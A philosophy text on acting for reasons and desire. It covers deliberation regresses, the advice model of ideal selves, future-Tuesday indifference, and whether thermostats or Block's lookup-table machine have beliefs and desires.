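### Why deliberation cannot always come first

A critic might say that Emily's unhappiness and Huck's reluctance are things that merely happen to them, and that people respond to reasons only when they deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder argued in 2012 that this view leads to an infinite regress:

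1. Deliberating is something people do voluntarily. Nora can think about a job offer now, put it off until tomorrow, or stop halfway.
2. People do voluntary things for reasons. Nora thinks longer about the job than about tea because more depends on it.
3. Suppose that a person can do something for a reason only if she has first deliberated about whether to do it.
4. Then Nora can deliberate about the job for a reason only if she has first deliberated about whether to deliberate. That would require still earlier deliberation, and so on without end.
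5. Nobody can carry out an endless series of deliberations.
6. So if the supposition in step 3 were true, nobody could deliberate for a reason, and therefore nobody could do anything for a reason. But people do, so the supposition is false.

It follows that people can respond to reasons without deliberating or choosing to respond. They rely on this ability even while deliberating. When Nora remembers that the job is in Leeds, she finds it less attractive without first deciding whether to let the location count against it.

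Smithies and Weiss accept a regress of their own as harmless, but it concerns only the reasons a person *has*. She can have endlessly many reasons without doing anything, whereas deliberating takes time. An opponent might therefore say that Nora acts for a reason if she *would* have reached the same decision by deliberating, even if she never does. But we would still have to explain what makes the imagined deliberation a response to reasons. If the explanation appeals to another imagined deliberation, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. If it appeals to something else, then there is a way to respond to reasons without deliberating.

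One could also deny the first premise, since people often find themselves deliberating without having chosen to, but this would stop the regress only at the point where deliberation begins. The person still has to respond to each consideration as it comes up, and she can't deliberate about every response.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a useful tool, but not the source of our ability to act for reasons. Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, quotes their summary: "Reason plays a limited, contingent, and modest role in human life." The regress alone doesn't prove that reason's role is so modest. It shows that some responses to reasons need no deliberation, but not that Huck's reluctance is one of them. It is also compatible with a weaker requirement, on which an undeliberated response counts as a response to reasons unless the person has deliberated and decided against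 it. Huck and Emily don't meet that requirement, so Arpaly needs the details of their cases as well as the regress.

### Desire as a form of learning

If deliberation doesn't make it possible to act for reasons, something else must. Arpaly and Schroeder (2014), in *In praise of desire*, argue that basic desires do. They call these *intrinsic desires* and identify them with states of the brain's reward system. Haas, in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, traces the definition to a 2004 book by Timothy Schroeder.

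"Reward" is defined here by its role in learning. When things turn out better than the reward system predicted, it produces a signal that strengthens the brain connections that were active beforehand, and the signal changes in the opposite direction when things turn out worse. On this theory, a person desires something when their representation of it counts as a reward in this kind of learning. Huck wants Jim to be safe if representing Jim as safe helps to produce the signal.

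Such a state commonly causes pleasure, attention and impulses to act, but these effects aren't what make it a desire. The theory therefore distinguishes a desire from a mere impulse. Quinn's radio man is disposed to turn radios on, but he has a desire to do so only if the sound or sight of a radio coming on acts as a reward for him, so that he tends to learn whatever gets radios turned on. The theory also explains how Huck could want to protect Jim without approving of the desire or even knowing that he has it, since a person's reward system can learn without his consent. It also offers an account of addiction, in which a drug produces a reward response out of proportion to how much the addict values it.

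Koi finds the evidence for the theory robust but not conclusive, and worries that the theory has no place for authenticity. People learn to want new things from their surroundings, and someone who has never had much may learn to want very little. A desire might be the same state of the reward system whether a person acquired it through long experience, indoctrination or a surgeon's electrode, so the theory gives no way to distinguish an authentic desire from an implanted one.

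Koi suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could say either that the distinction is unnecessary or that it depends on facts other than the nature of desire. The whole self theory supplies some of those facts, because an implanted desire will often, though not always, conflict with what the person already cares about. Suppose a surgeon gives a selfish man a deep concern for strangers and removes every attitude that conflicts with it. Arpaly allows that a new concern can be deep. In one of her examples, a teacher who was indifferent to his students reads a novel about teaching and becomes devoted to them, and his devotion may be as deep as that of a colleague who has cared for decades. If we hesitate to give the surgeon's patient the same credit, it is probably because the teacher learned something about his students from the novel, while the patient learned nothing from the surgery. Neither the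 reward theory nor the whole self theory accounts for this difference in how the two men came to care.

The surgery may not affect what reasons the man has. Strangers who need help give him an objective reason to help them, however he came to care about them. But if the surgeon had made him want to count blades of grass, he would have a reason to count them only if a desire can give a reason by itself.

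## The defeated squash player and his advisor

In the same essay as the mother at the bath, Watson mentions a squash player who is suffering a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Like the mother, the player sees nothing good in what he wants to do. Michael Smith later developed the example to work out what someone in this state has reason to do.

Suppose that the match is over and the opponent is waiting to shake hands. The player is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes near him, so he would do better to leave the court without a word and cool down. He would shake hands if he were calm, but that doesn't show that he has a reason to do so now.

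### What he would do and what he would advise

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) distinguishes two ways of using an ideal self to explain reasons. On the *example model*, a person has a reason to do whatever a fully rational version of her would want to do in her place. On the *advice model*, she has a reason to do whatever that rational version, knowing what she is really like, would want her to do. The squash player's rational self would shake hands if he were on the court himself, but as an advisor he would want the actual player to leave.

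The example model gives the wrong answer when a person's reasons depend on her own failings. If Nora doesn't know when her train leaves, she has a reason to look it up, but a fully informed Nora wouldn't want to because she would already know. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*.

Self-control raises the same problem. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines a man who cares only about having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would bring him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but the chocolate is in front of him and he wants it more. Suppose he can make himself choose the apple only by pinching himself hard. His ideal self isn't tempted and eats the apple. As an advisor, though, the ideal self would count the pain of the pinch, and if that pain were bad enough, he would tell the actual man to have the chocolate.

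Peter Railton had proposed an advisor of this kind in *Moral Realism* (1986), as part of an account of what is good for a person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, who has full and vivid knowledge of the first one's body, mind and surroundings and makes no mistakes about the means to an end. The second Lonnie would want the first to want clear fluids, and on Railton's view that makes clear fluids good for the first Lonnie.

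Philip Pettit and Smith, whom Tubert quotes, say that the squash player has "no reason at all" to shake hands. That seems too strong. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may sometimes plan around their own predictable bad conduct, but that what they would ideally do still has some importance of its own. This would explain why the player may owe his opponent an apology the next day, and why leaving is only second best. But if he could control himself with effort and shake hands, predicting that he would lose his temper is a poor excuse for walking off.

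### A route from what one already wants

The advisor is a version of the player himself, rather than his coach or a wise stranger, because of Williams's idea that a person's reasons must depend on what already motivates her. Williams called this her *subjective motivational set*, which includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of judging things. On his view, she has a reason to do something only if "a sound deliberative route" leads to it from this set.

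In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams takes a broad view of what deliberation can do. A person can look for the cheapest or most pleasant way to get what she wants, arrange two activities so that she has time for both, or decide which matters more to her. If she wants an entertaining evening, she can work out what would count as one. She can also imagine her aim more vividly and find that she no longer wants it, or that she wants something new. Williams sees no fixed boundary between rational thought of this kind and inspiration or conversion.

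Reasons that depend on such a route are *internal*. *External* reasons would hold whatever the person's motivations were. Williams takes an example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. The family might say that he has a reason to join anyway, and Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

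1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he enlisted.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain her intentional actions.
3. Owen has no motive to enlist. So he would have to come to believe what his family say, and gain a motive by doing so.
4. A rousing speech might have that effect, but this isn't enough to show that the family are right. Owen must gain the motive by deliberating correctly.
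5. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If he could reach the new motive from those, the reason was internal all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

Value-based theorists can dispute the last step by saying that Owen might come to see something worthwhile in soldiering without deriving that value from anything he wanted before. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines newer arguments for Williams's conclusion, including some that tie reasons to good deliberation, and finds that none of them sufficiently supports it.

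Williams accepted an awkward consequence of his view. If a man needs medicine but has no false beliefs and could not come to want it by deliberating from any motive he has, then he has no internal reason to take it. Williams added that we seldom know that all these conditions hold. When we insist that such a man has a reason, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well.

The link with motivation also causes trouble for the advice model. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that when Smith ties reasons to advice, he is no longer describing internal reasons. Advice from the player's calm self may not move him while he is furious. Tubert answers that the advisor considers what the person is able to do and so won't recommend anything he can't. The player can leave the court, but he may be too angry to see that he should. If he still has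 a reason to leave, his friends may have to act on it for him.

### Winding the clock

An advisor needs desires as well as information, and philosophers disagree about which desires she should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals. One requires only that the ideal self have no relevant false beliefs, another requires "cognitive psychotherapy", and a third requires perfect virtue.

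Tubert thinks the advisor must hold the person's basic desires fixed. If Nora wants to catch the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach, her advisor will drop the first desire on learning that the bus goes elsewhere. The desire to go to the beach isn't based on any other desire, so the advisor can't criticise it in the same way. The same would be true of any basic desire, however odd or isolated. If the squash player's desire to hit his opponent is basic, he seems to have a small reason to do it on Tubert's account.

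Smith allows more criticism. In *Internal Reasons* (2009, first published in 1995), he connects what it is desirable for a person to do with what she would want if she were fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that a fully rational person has all the relevant information and that her basic desires are suitably general and form a coherent and unified set. He had in mind the way people revise their moral opinions, by looking for principles that fit their judgements about cases and then adjusting both.

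Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, notes that Williams gives knowledge and imagination separate roles in correct deliberation. Smith treats imagination's role as a kind of coherence requirement, under which someone who is pleased when she imagines a thing should also be disposed to bring it about. This requirement doesn't count against Quinn's radio man, because he is disposed to act but isn't pleased.

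Suppose Nora has moved into her late aunt's house and wants to wind the hall clock every evening. The clock keeps terrible time, she doesn't like its chime, and she isn't winding it for anyone's sake. The idea just appeals to her. How her ideal self would view this desire depends on what else she wants.

Nora may notice that she also wants to keep her aunt's roses alive, answer letters from her aunt's friends, and mend the old gate when a new one would be cheaper. None of these desires comes from the others. Adding a general desire to look after what her aunt left behind would explain and justify them all, and make her desires more unified. Smith's ideal Nora would therefore have the general desire, and would want the actual Nora to wind the clock because of it. This changes the original desire slightly, because if the clock turned out to have belonged to a previous tenant, Nora would no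 longer have this reason to wind it.

Now suppose she doesn't care about her aunt's things, the clock's chime wakes her lodger's baby, and she badly wants the baby to sleep. None of her other desires supports her wish to wind the clock, and one conflicts with it, so her ideal self would probably drop the wish.

In a third version, the wish to wind a clock fits with nothing else in the agent's psychology but does no harm. A perfectly unified set of desires might not include it. But Smith now claims only that *some* basic desires are open to this kind of criticism, and this one may well be exempt.

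| Account | What makes the ideal self ideal | What happens to a harmless basic desire that fits with nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | True beliefs, imagination and sound deliberation | It stays, unless reflection or imagination removes it |
| Railton | Full, vivid information and no mistakes about means | It stays, unless the information would remove it |
| Tubert | Sound deliberation from the person's actual basic desires | It stays |
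| Smith in *The Moral Problem* | Full information, and general, coherent and unified desires | It may go, stay, or become part of a more general desire |

A single, very general desire could unify almost any set of desires. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith thought that the non-moral desires shared by all ideal agents would be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. Nora's ideal self could then want her to wind the clock just because she wants to wind it. If the radio man's state is a desire, his ideal self could want him to turn on radios for the same reason. So a requirement of unity excludes odd desires only if there is a limit on how general the unifying desire may be, and it isn't clear what that limit should be.

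Even if the ideal Nora lacks the desire, the actual Nora still has it, and her advisor must take it into account. If she lies awake whenever the clock has stopped, the best advice may be to wind it and muffle the chime. Likewise, the squash player's advisor has no wish to hit anyone, but he tells the player to leave because the player has that wish. An isolated desire can therefore change what an advisor recommends even if the advisor sees no value in satisfying it.

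### Why should desires fit together?

Incoherence among beliefs is a sign of error. If Nora believes both that the shop shuts at six and that it is open all night, at least one of her beliefs is false. Desires are neither true nor false, as Smith accepts, so a set of unrelated desires need not contain a mistake. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that people can deliberate rationally without making their desires systematically justifiable. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, goes further and denies that what we have reason to do is what we would want if we were fully rational.

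In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith develops an idea of Judith Thomson's that might help. Many mental states can be correct or incorrect. A belief is correct if it is true, trust if the person is trustworthy, and a desire if its object is desirable. If "desirable" means roughly "what we would want if we were fully informed and rational", a desire is incorrect when our fully informed and rational selves would not share it. This explains what is wrong with an irrational desire, but it doesn't show that having a jumble of desires is irrational.

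A person's desires jointly determine which means she should take. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, says that he wants money and could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but that he isn't irrational for having no desire to kill her. His other desires rule out killing her as a means. But this doesn't show that a basic desire must fit with a person's other desires to give her any reason at all.

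Making someone's desires more coherent can also make them worse. The easiest way to make them coherent is to remove those that fit least, which may be the best ones. Goebbels's attacks of compassion conflicted with almost everything else he wanted, and a fully coherent Goebbels might not have had them.

### Would every advisor agree?

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith hoped to prevent this by holding that something is desirable only if every fully rational agent would want it. Williams did not require this agreement, and thought that people who start with different motives may deliberate well and still end up with different reasons. Smith now explains that the agreement had to include every *possible* agent, because if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would agree, but in another possible world everyone might want only something else.

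Smith now thinks that his argument that all ideal reasoners would agree failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments and organise their views as carefully as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon arrives at a theory based on principles that people could reasonably accept. If all ideal reasoners agree, at least one of the two must have gone wrong. But we can't tell which without already knowing what is desirable, and the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that. Smith had tried to disqualify poor reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he couldn't say what counted as either without assuming an answer.

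His new argument starts from what an agent is. In outline, it runs:

1. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants, and acts on them.
2. Agents can be better or worse at being agents, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts. The best agents reliably do what they have reason to do.
3. An agent's own desires can interfere with this. For example, a person may do something today that ruins her ability to think or act tomorrow.
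4. So an ideal agent must want to keep these abilities, and must want not to interfere with her own later use of them.
5. Other people can also interfere. Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that each of them wants everyone to have these abilities and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

Since every ideal self would have these desires, everyone would have a reason to help other people and avoid interfering with them, whatever their own desires. Their other reasons would still vary with their desires. Smith also holds that someone has a normative reason only if she can think of herself as open to criticism for ignoring it. He concludes that infants and sharks have no normative reasons, whereas Smithies and Weiss allow that animals can have them.

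The fifth step is open to doubt. If Nora has no wish to interfere with other people, that protects them, but her own protection depends on their wishes, so it isn't obvious why she would be a worse agent without concern for others. The second step also faces a difficulty. In his reply to Parfit, Smith points out that lying to the security guard may be a good move for a burglar, but that this gives nobody a reason to want to lie. He needs to explain why the standards for being a good agent are different. Perhaps they differ because a burglar can give up burglary, while anyone who asks what she has reason to do is already an agent.

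### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds its pains as much as anyone would. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the days of the week are only a convention.

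His attitude looks like an isolated exception to a sensible general concern, so a requirement of generality seems to count against it. But lack of generality can't be its only fault, because a man who was indifferent to pain on *every* future day would have a more general attitude and be even worse at looking after himself.

The exception can also become well integrated. Suppose the man has organised his life around Tuesdays for years. He books his dental appointments and does his most dangerous work on that day, and he explains why to anyone who asks. His indifference guides his planning, and he has conscious access to it. Suppose it also fits with everything else he wants. It is still hard to believe he has good reason to choose the more painful operation.

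Sharon Street (2009), in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, argues that he could have. She calls people like him *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Another is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people, and whose other attitudes all support this. For Street, a person's reasons depend on their own evaluative attitudes and what follows from them, so a fully coherent Caligula would have a reason to torture people, though we would have excellent reasons to lock him up. She thinks this seems absurd mainly because we don't imagine such people in enough detail. Any real man who booked the Tuesday operation would probably dread it as Monday night wore on, and remember how he had regretted the last one. These reactions would give him grounds for changing his mind. Someone without them would be very unlike us, and our confidence about ordinary people's reasons may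 not extend to him.

Another response, from Smith, is that full coherence rules out indifference to agony. On his account, a fully coherent person wants to keep her abilities to think and to act. Agony destroys both, and he suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. She would therefore want to avoid all future agony, including agony on Tuesdays.

This argument seems to give the wrong reason for avoiding agony. A general anaesthetic also stops a person from thinking and acting, but nearly everyone would choose to sleep through an operation rather than spend it in agony. The argument also leaves out lesser pains. A man with a bad toothache may be able to work more or less as usual, so Smith hasn't shown that the man would be incoherent if he didn't care about having one next Tuesday.

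The value-based reply is more direct. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit holds that desires never provide reasons. Facts about what is worth achieving or avoiding give us reasons both to want things and to pursue them. On this view, what agony is like gives the man a reason to want to avoid it, and agony is no better on a Tuesday. His desires may be perfectly coherent, but he fails to respond to this reason. Most people would say something similar about him. But Parfit can say little to a man who knows exactly what agony is like and still sees no reason to avoid it on Tuesday, because Parfit thinks nobody can explain in other terms what it is for a fact to count in favour of something.

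A desire-based theorist can also appeal to what the man will want on Tuesday, when he will hate the pain. If his later desires give him reasons now, he has a reason to choose Wednesday. To avoid this reply, we would have to imagine someone who doesn't mind the pain even while he is having it, but it is doubtful that such a person would be in agony.

### What a friend should do

Nora can't consult her ideal self, so she has to rely on her brother for advice. Suppose she is going away for a fortnight and asks him to wind the clock. He correctly thinks that her wish fits with nothing else she wants. He can tell her which way to turn the key without conceding that turning it has any point. As Darwall and Dancy agree, we often advise people on how to pursue aims that we think they have no reason to pursue.

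Parfit would allow that Nora's brother has a reason to wind the stopped clock if she would otherwise fret about it. But this reason, like the addict's reason to take heroin, comes from discomfort and not from desire, and it disappears if Nora will forget about the clock as soon as she leaves.

Darwall thinks respect can provide a further reason. He compares a daughter who refuses broccoli at age one with the same daughter refusing it in middle age. Her parents may reasonably give the baby's refusal no weight in itself. But when the grown woman doesn't want broccoli, that is a reason not to press her, and in a matter like this it should settle the question. She can treat it as a reason too, since simply giving in to her parents might show too little respect for herself as their equal.

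Darwall thinks beliefs are different. If Nora believes without evidence that the clock is Victorian, her belief gives nobody a reason to think it is. We can dismiss a groundless belief as a mere appearance, but her desires and convictions are part of the standpoint from which she leads her life.

Darwall's main example is a woman who asks a friend whether to end a very early pregnancy. She is convinced that abortion amounts to murder, but having the child would cause her serious hardship and her will is weak. The friend thinks early abortion is permissible and says so, but the woman doesn't change her mind. Darwall holds that the friend could then reasonably tell her that she shouldn't have the abortion if she really feels that way. Her integrity is at stake, so her conviction gives her a reason against the abortion even if the conviction is mistaken. The friend may still think the hardship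 is a stronger reason for it.

The woman's conviction gives her this reason partly because it is deep, and a passing qualm would matter much less. The daughter's dislike of broccoli can give a reason without being deep or fitting with anything else about her, and so can Nora's wish to wind the clock. If her brother let the clock stop because he thought her desires should be more coherent, she could fairly complain that the clock was hers and that winding it would have taken him twenty seconds.

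He has better grounds for discounting a desire that Nora herself disowns. If she asks him in May to keep cigarettes away from her and begs him for one in June, he can refuse out of respect for her earlier request. He is relying on her own view of the craving, not on his opinion of how well it fits with her other desires.

The squash player's wish is different again, because he wants to hit another man in the face. A friend who steers him towards the changing room doesn't disrespect him, and doesn't first have to decide whether the wish is isolated. If the player had been planning the attack for months, his wish would be much better integrated, and his friend would have even more reason to stop him.

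Parfit's man is a harder case for his friends. Suppose that on Friday he asks for the more painful operation on Tuesday instead of the less painful one on Wednesday. It is his own body, he understands the facts, and nobody else will suffer. But on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop, and he will be as much an adult then as he is on Friday. A friend who respects his wishes has to consider both what he wants on Friday and what he will want on Tuesday, and should at least try to persuade him to choose Wednesday.

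## The thermostat

Parfit's man has a strange attitude to Tuesdays, but nobody doubts that he wants things. It is less clear whether a thermostat does. Suppose a thermostat in a hallway turns the boiler on when the temperature falls below 20 degrees and off when it reaches 20. We can say that it wants the hall to be at 20 degrees, and that it turns on the boiler because it believes the hall is too cold. On the simplest dispositional theory of desire, the first part of this description seems literally true, since the thermostat is disposed to act in ways that bring the hall to 20 degrees. Most people would call the description a figure of speech. If they are right, we should be able to say what a device would need for it to be literally true.

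### Three ways to predict behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we rely on its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will pursue those goals in light of those beliefs.

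In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. Someone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. Martians who knew the position of every particle could predict this too, but they would have to calculate, among much else, how the car would slow down at a junction. Dennett thinks that Martians who only did physics would miss a real pattern, since the wine would still have arrived if the husband had taken a different road or gone to a different shop.

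Dennett concludes that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best understood by attributing them. How well the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour is an objective fact, so on this view whether it has beliefs is not a matter of opinion.

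The obvious objection is that the strategy works for everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it does stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and made up the beliefs to fit. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that we should use terms like "believes" and "wants" only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those occasions. The hall thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one mechanism explains every time it turns on the boiler. Dennett is more willing to credit the thermostat with beliefs, but he too regards it as a degenerate case.

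### Adding to the thermostat

We might credit the thermostat with a handful of beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett points out that this is already too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. All we can really say is that it can believe that A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. He then imagines adding to the device. We can follow what each addition does to the meaning of these letters:

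1. The bare device has one sensor and one switch. A could be the temperature of a room, but if we connected the same device to different equipment, it could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train.
2. We add an eye that can recognise people who are huddled together and shivering. The same inner state can now arise in two ways. It no longer makes much sense to say that it is about water in a tank, since shivering people are no sign of a low tank.
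3. We add an ear, so that people can tell the device how cold it is, and some facts about geography. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it concludes that it is probably somewhere cold. Any interpretation of its states must now make sense of this inference as well.
4. We add new means of action. The device chooses a fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the strips that keep draughts out. K is no longer just the flipping of a switch, and what these actions have in common is that they help to keep a room warm.
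5. By now we can't simply move the device to a water tank. It would detect that its surroundings had changed, and its inner states would change in response.

These additions give each state more causes and effects, so there are fewer things it could be about. Dennett says that there is "no magic moment" at which the device acquires real beliefs, and that no amount of complexity rules out every other interpretation in principle. Even a woman moved overnight to an exact replica of the Earth wouldn't notice the change.

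Attributing beliefs also becomes more useful as the device becomes more complex. We learn nothing about the original thermostat from "it wants the hall at 20 degrees" that we couldn't learn from "it turns on the boiler below 20". But suppose the enriched device's usual fuel dealer doubles his prices, and someone mentions that a cold spell is coming. We can predict that the device will order extra fuel from another dealer, even if it has never done so before and we know nothing about its circuits. It would still fail Evans's test for belief, because it uses its information only to keep the room warm.

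### Why one belief is never enough

Donald Davidson gives a more general reason why attitudes can't come singly. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, argues that we can't assign beliefs to someone one at a time, because the content of each belief depends on its place in a pattern of other attitudes. He compares this with measuring length. If we write L(x, y) for "x is longer than y", then any three rods must obey this rule:

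If L(a, b) and L(b, c), then L(a, c).

Suppose we compare three rods in pairs and find that a sticks out beyond b, b beyond c, and c beyond a. We couldn't assign the rods three lengths that fit these results. We could say that the test was faulty or that the rods weren't rigid, but if we gave up the rule that "longer than" is transitive, we would have no use for the idea of length.

According to Davidson (2004), norms of rationality play the same part when we attribute attitudes. In *Problems of Rationality*, he imagines a woman who clearly believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that seems to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. He accepts that people are sometimes irrational, but if someone's remarks about Tahiti hardly ever fitted together, we would have no grounds for saying that she had beliefs about Tahiti at all, even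 confused ones.

Davidson therefore sets demanding conditions for a machine to have desires. A computer that wanted to win at chess would need to know what it is to win at anything, what a rule is, and that people do some things for their own sake. It would also need other desires, since ordinary desires compete with one another and fade when repeatedly frustrated. "To have one desire, it is necessary to have many," he writes. On this view, the number on a thermostat's dial may represent an end, but the thermostat doesn't *have* that end. Davidson also requires a history of learning from the world. If the enriched device had just left the factory with facts about frost stored in its memory, it would have no beliefs about frost, because it would not yet have learned anything from experience. He sees no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't meet all these conditions.

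The comparison with length supports the claim that attitudes come in patterns, but it doesn't show how large the pattern must be. A four-year-old can want very much to win at snap while having only a hazy idea of what a rule is.

### The machine with a list

Dennett and Davidson start from how well we can make sense of a thing's behaviour. On the rival view, *representationalism*, a belief or desire is an inner state that represents something and combines with other such states to cause behaviour. Representationalists think two things could behave in exactly the same way even if only one of them had beliefs.

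Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, supports this with an imaginary machine. His target is the idea that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever one types to it must be intelligent. The machine works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many things a person can type in that time.
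2. They keep only those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They might choose the remarks that Block's Aunt Bertha would make.
3. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line.
4. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It continues in this way for the rest of the hour.

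The judge would find the machine a good conversationalist, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. Suppose it tells the judge that it would love some tea, and later asks whether the kettle has boiled. If Aunt Bertha said these things, her wish for tea would have prompted both remarks. The machine has no state that prompts both, only lines that fit together because a programmer made sure they did.

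Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, and not about desire in particular. But he finds it plausible that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and other states that change in response to one another and to the senses. That would explain why the machine isn't intelligent.

One might object that nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimates that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a merely conceivable counterexample can refute. They could amend the claim to say that an intelligent thing must produce sensible replies without searching through so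 many possibilities. But then they would be saying that intelligence depends partly on internal processing, which is what Block set out to show.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Davidson's view suggests one way to develop this reply. He thinks typed answers can never show that a thing means anything by its words, because the interpreter must also see how those words connect with objects around them both. Block's example can be adapted to meet this requirement. A robot's cameras might register only finitely many different pictures, so programmers could in principle store a movement for every possible sequence of them. Davidson could still say that such a robot has learned nothing from the world, but that is a fact about its past, which we couldn't discover by watching what the robot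 does now.

On both views, attitudes depend on inferential and deliberative integration. Interpretationists look for this integration in the breadth of a system's behaviour, while representationalists look for it in the connections among the system's inner states.

| | If a broad and rational pattern of behaviour is enough | If connected inner states are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The hall thermostat | Barely, because the pattern is so narrow | No, because its one state has nothing to combine with |
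| The enriched thermostat | Yes | Yes, if its states combine to produce what it does |
| A robot that works from a list | Yes | No |

The views will rarely disagree about anything that exists. Dennett himself expects a creature as versatile as a human to need an efficient system of inner representation, since no brain has room for a separate response to every situation. A wide range of behaviour is therefore very good evidence of inner connections. But if we found that a neighbour was working from a list of separate responses, most of us would probably decide that he had never wanted tea, which suggests that we care about the connections themselves.

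### Lemonade and evacuation orders

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that Dennett's method assumes people are far more rational than they are. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him of two cents. An ideally rational agent would never get a sum wrong, so if we credited the boy only with such an agent's beliefs, we couldn't describe his mistake. We would have similar trouble with odd desires. Stich's Brown collects spiders and wants a species that lives only in the desert. It's hard to believe that he *ought* to want one, but he does. It's just as hard to believe that Quinn's man ought to want his radios on, if he wants them on at all.

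Dennett replies that we start by assuming perfect rationality and then revise downward "as circumstances dictate". Most of what the boy does makes sense if we assume he can count, so we keep that assumption and allow for slips. Strange desires, like false beliefs, need a special explanation, and Brown's hobby provides one.

Stich prefers this version but thinks it doesn't need the ideal, because we measure other people against ourselves. We understand the boy because we make such mistakes too. Stich contrasts him with Otto, who must order an evacuation if a red light flashes. When it flashes, Otto does nothing. He says that he knew the instruction and noticed the light, but that giving the order didn't occur to him. We can't imagine failing that way, so we suspect that he is hiding something.

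This is a convincing account of how we understand one another, but it helps less with unfamiliar minds. The enriched thermostat might see a family huddled in front of a horror film and order more fuel. Few people would make this mistake, but we can easily predict it by asking what it would be reasonable to conclude from the little the device can see. Here Dennett's method works better than comparing the device with ourselves.

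Another of Stich's objections is harder to answer. Dennett had conceded that we would have to reconsider who has beliefs if some "people" turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled from a distance. Yet we could predict the puppets' behaviour as well as ever. An interpretationist could say that the beliefs are there but belong to the Martians. Block says something similar about a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions. This reply seems right, but it depends on what causes the behaviour as well as on how well we can predict it.

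### A goal without a reason

Even if the enriched thermostat satisfies both views and really has the goal of keeping the house at 20 degrees, it may still have no reason to buy fuel. The intentional stance can make it look as if it must have one, because we work out that the device ought to buy fuel, given its goal, and so predict that it will. But this "ought" means only that buying fuel would serve the goal. We can work out in the same way that Quinn's man ought to look for the key to the locked lounge, and predict that he will, without settling whether he has any reason to turn on the radio inside. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a worse one, so to protect his water pump he had to give the lightning a better and more obvious path. The advice was useful, but nobody thinks lightning has a reason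 to reach the ground.

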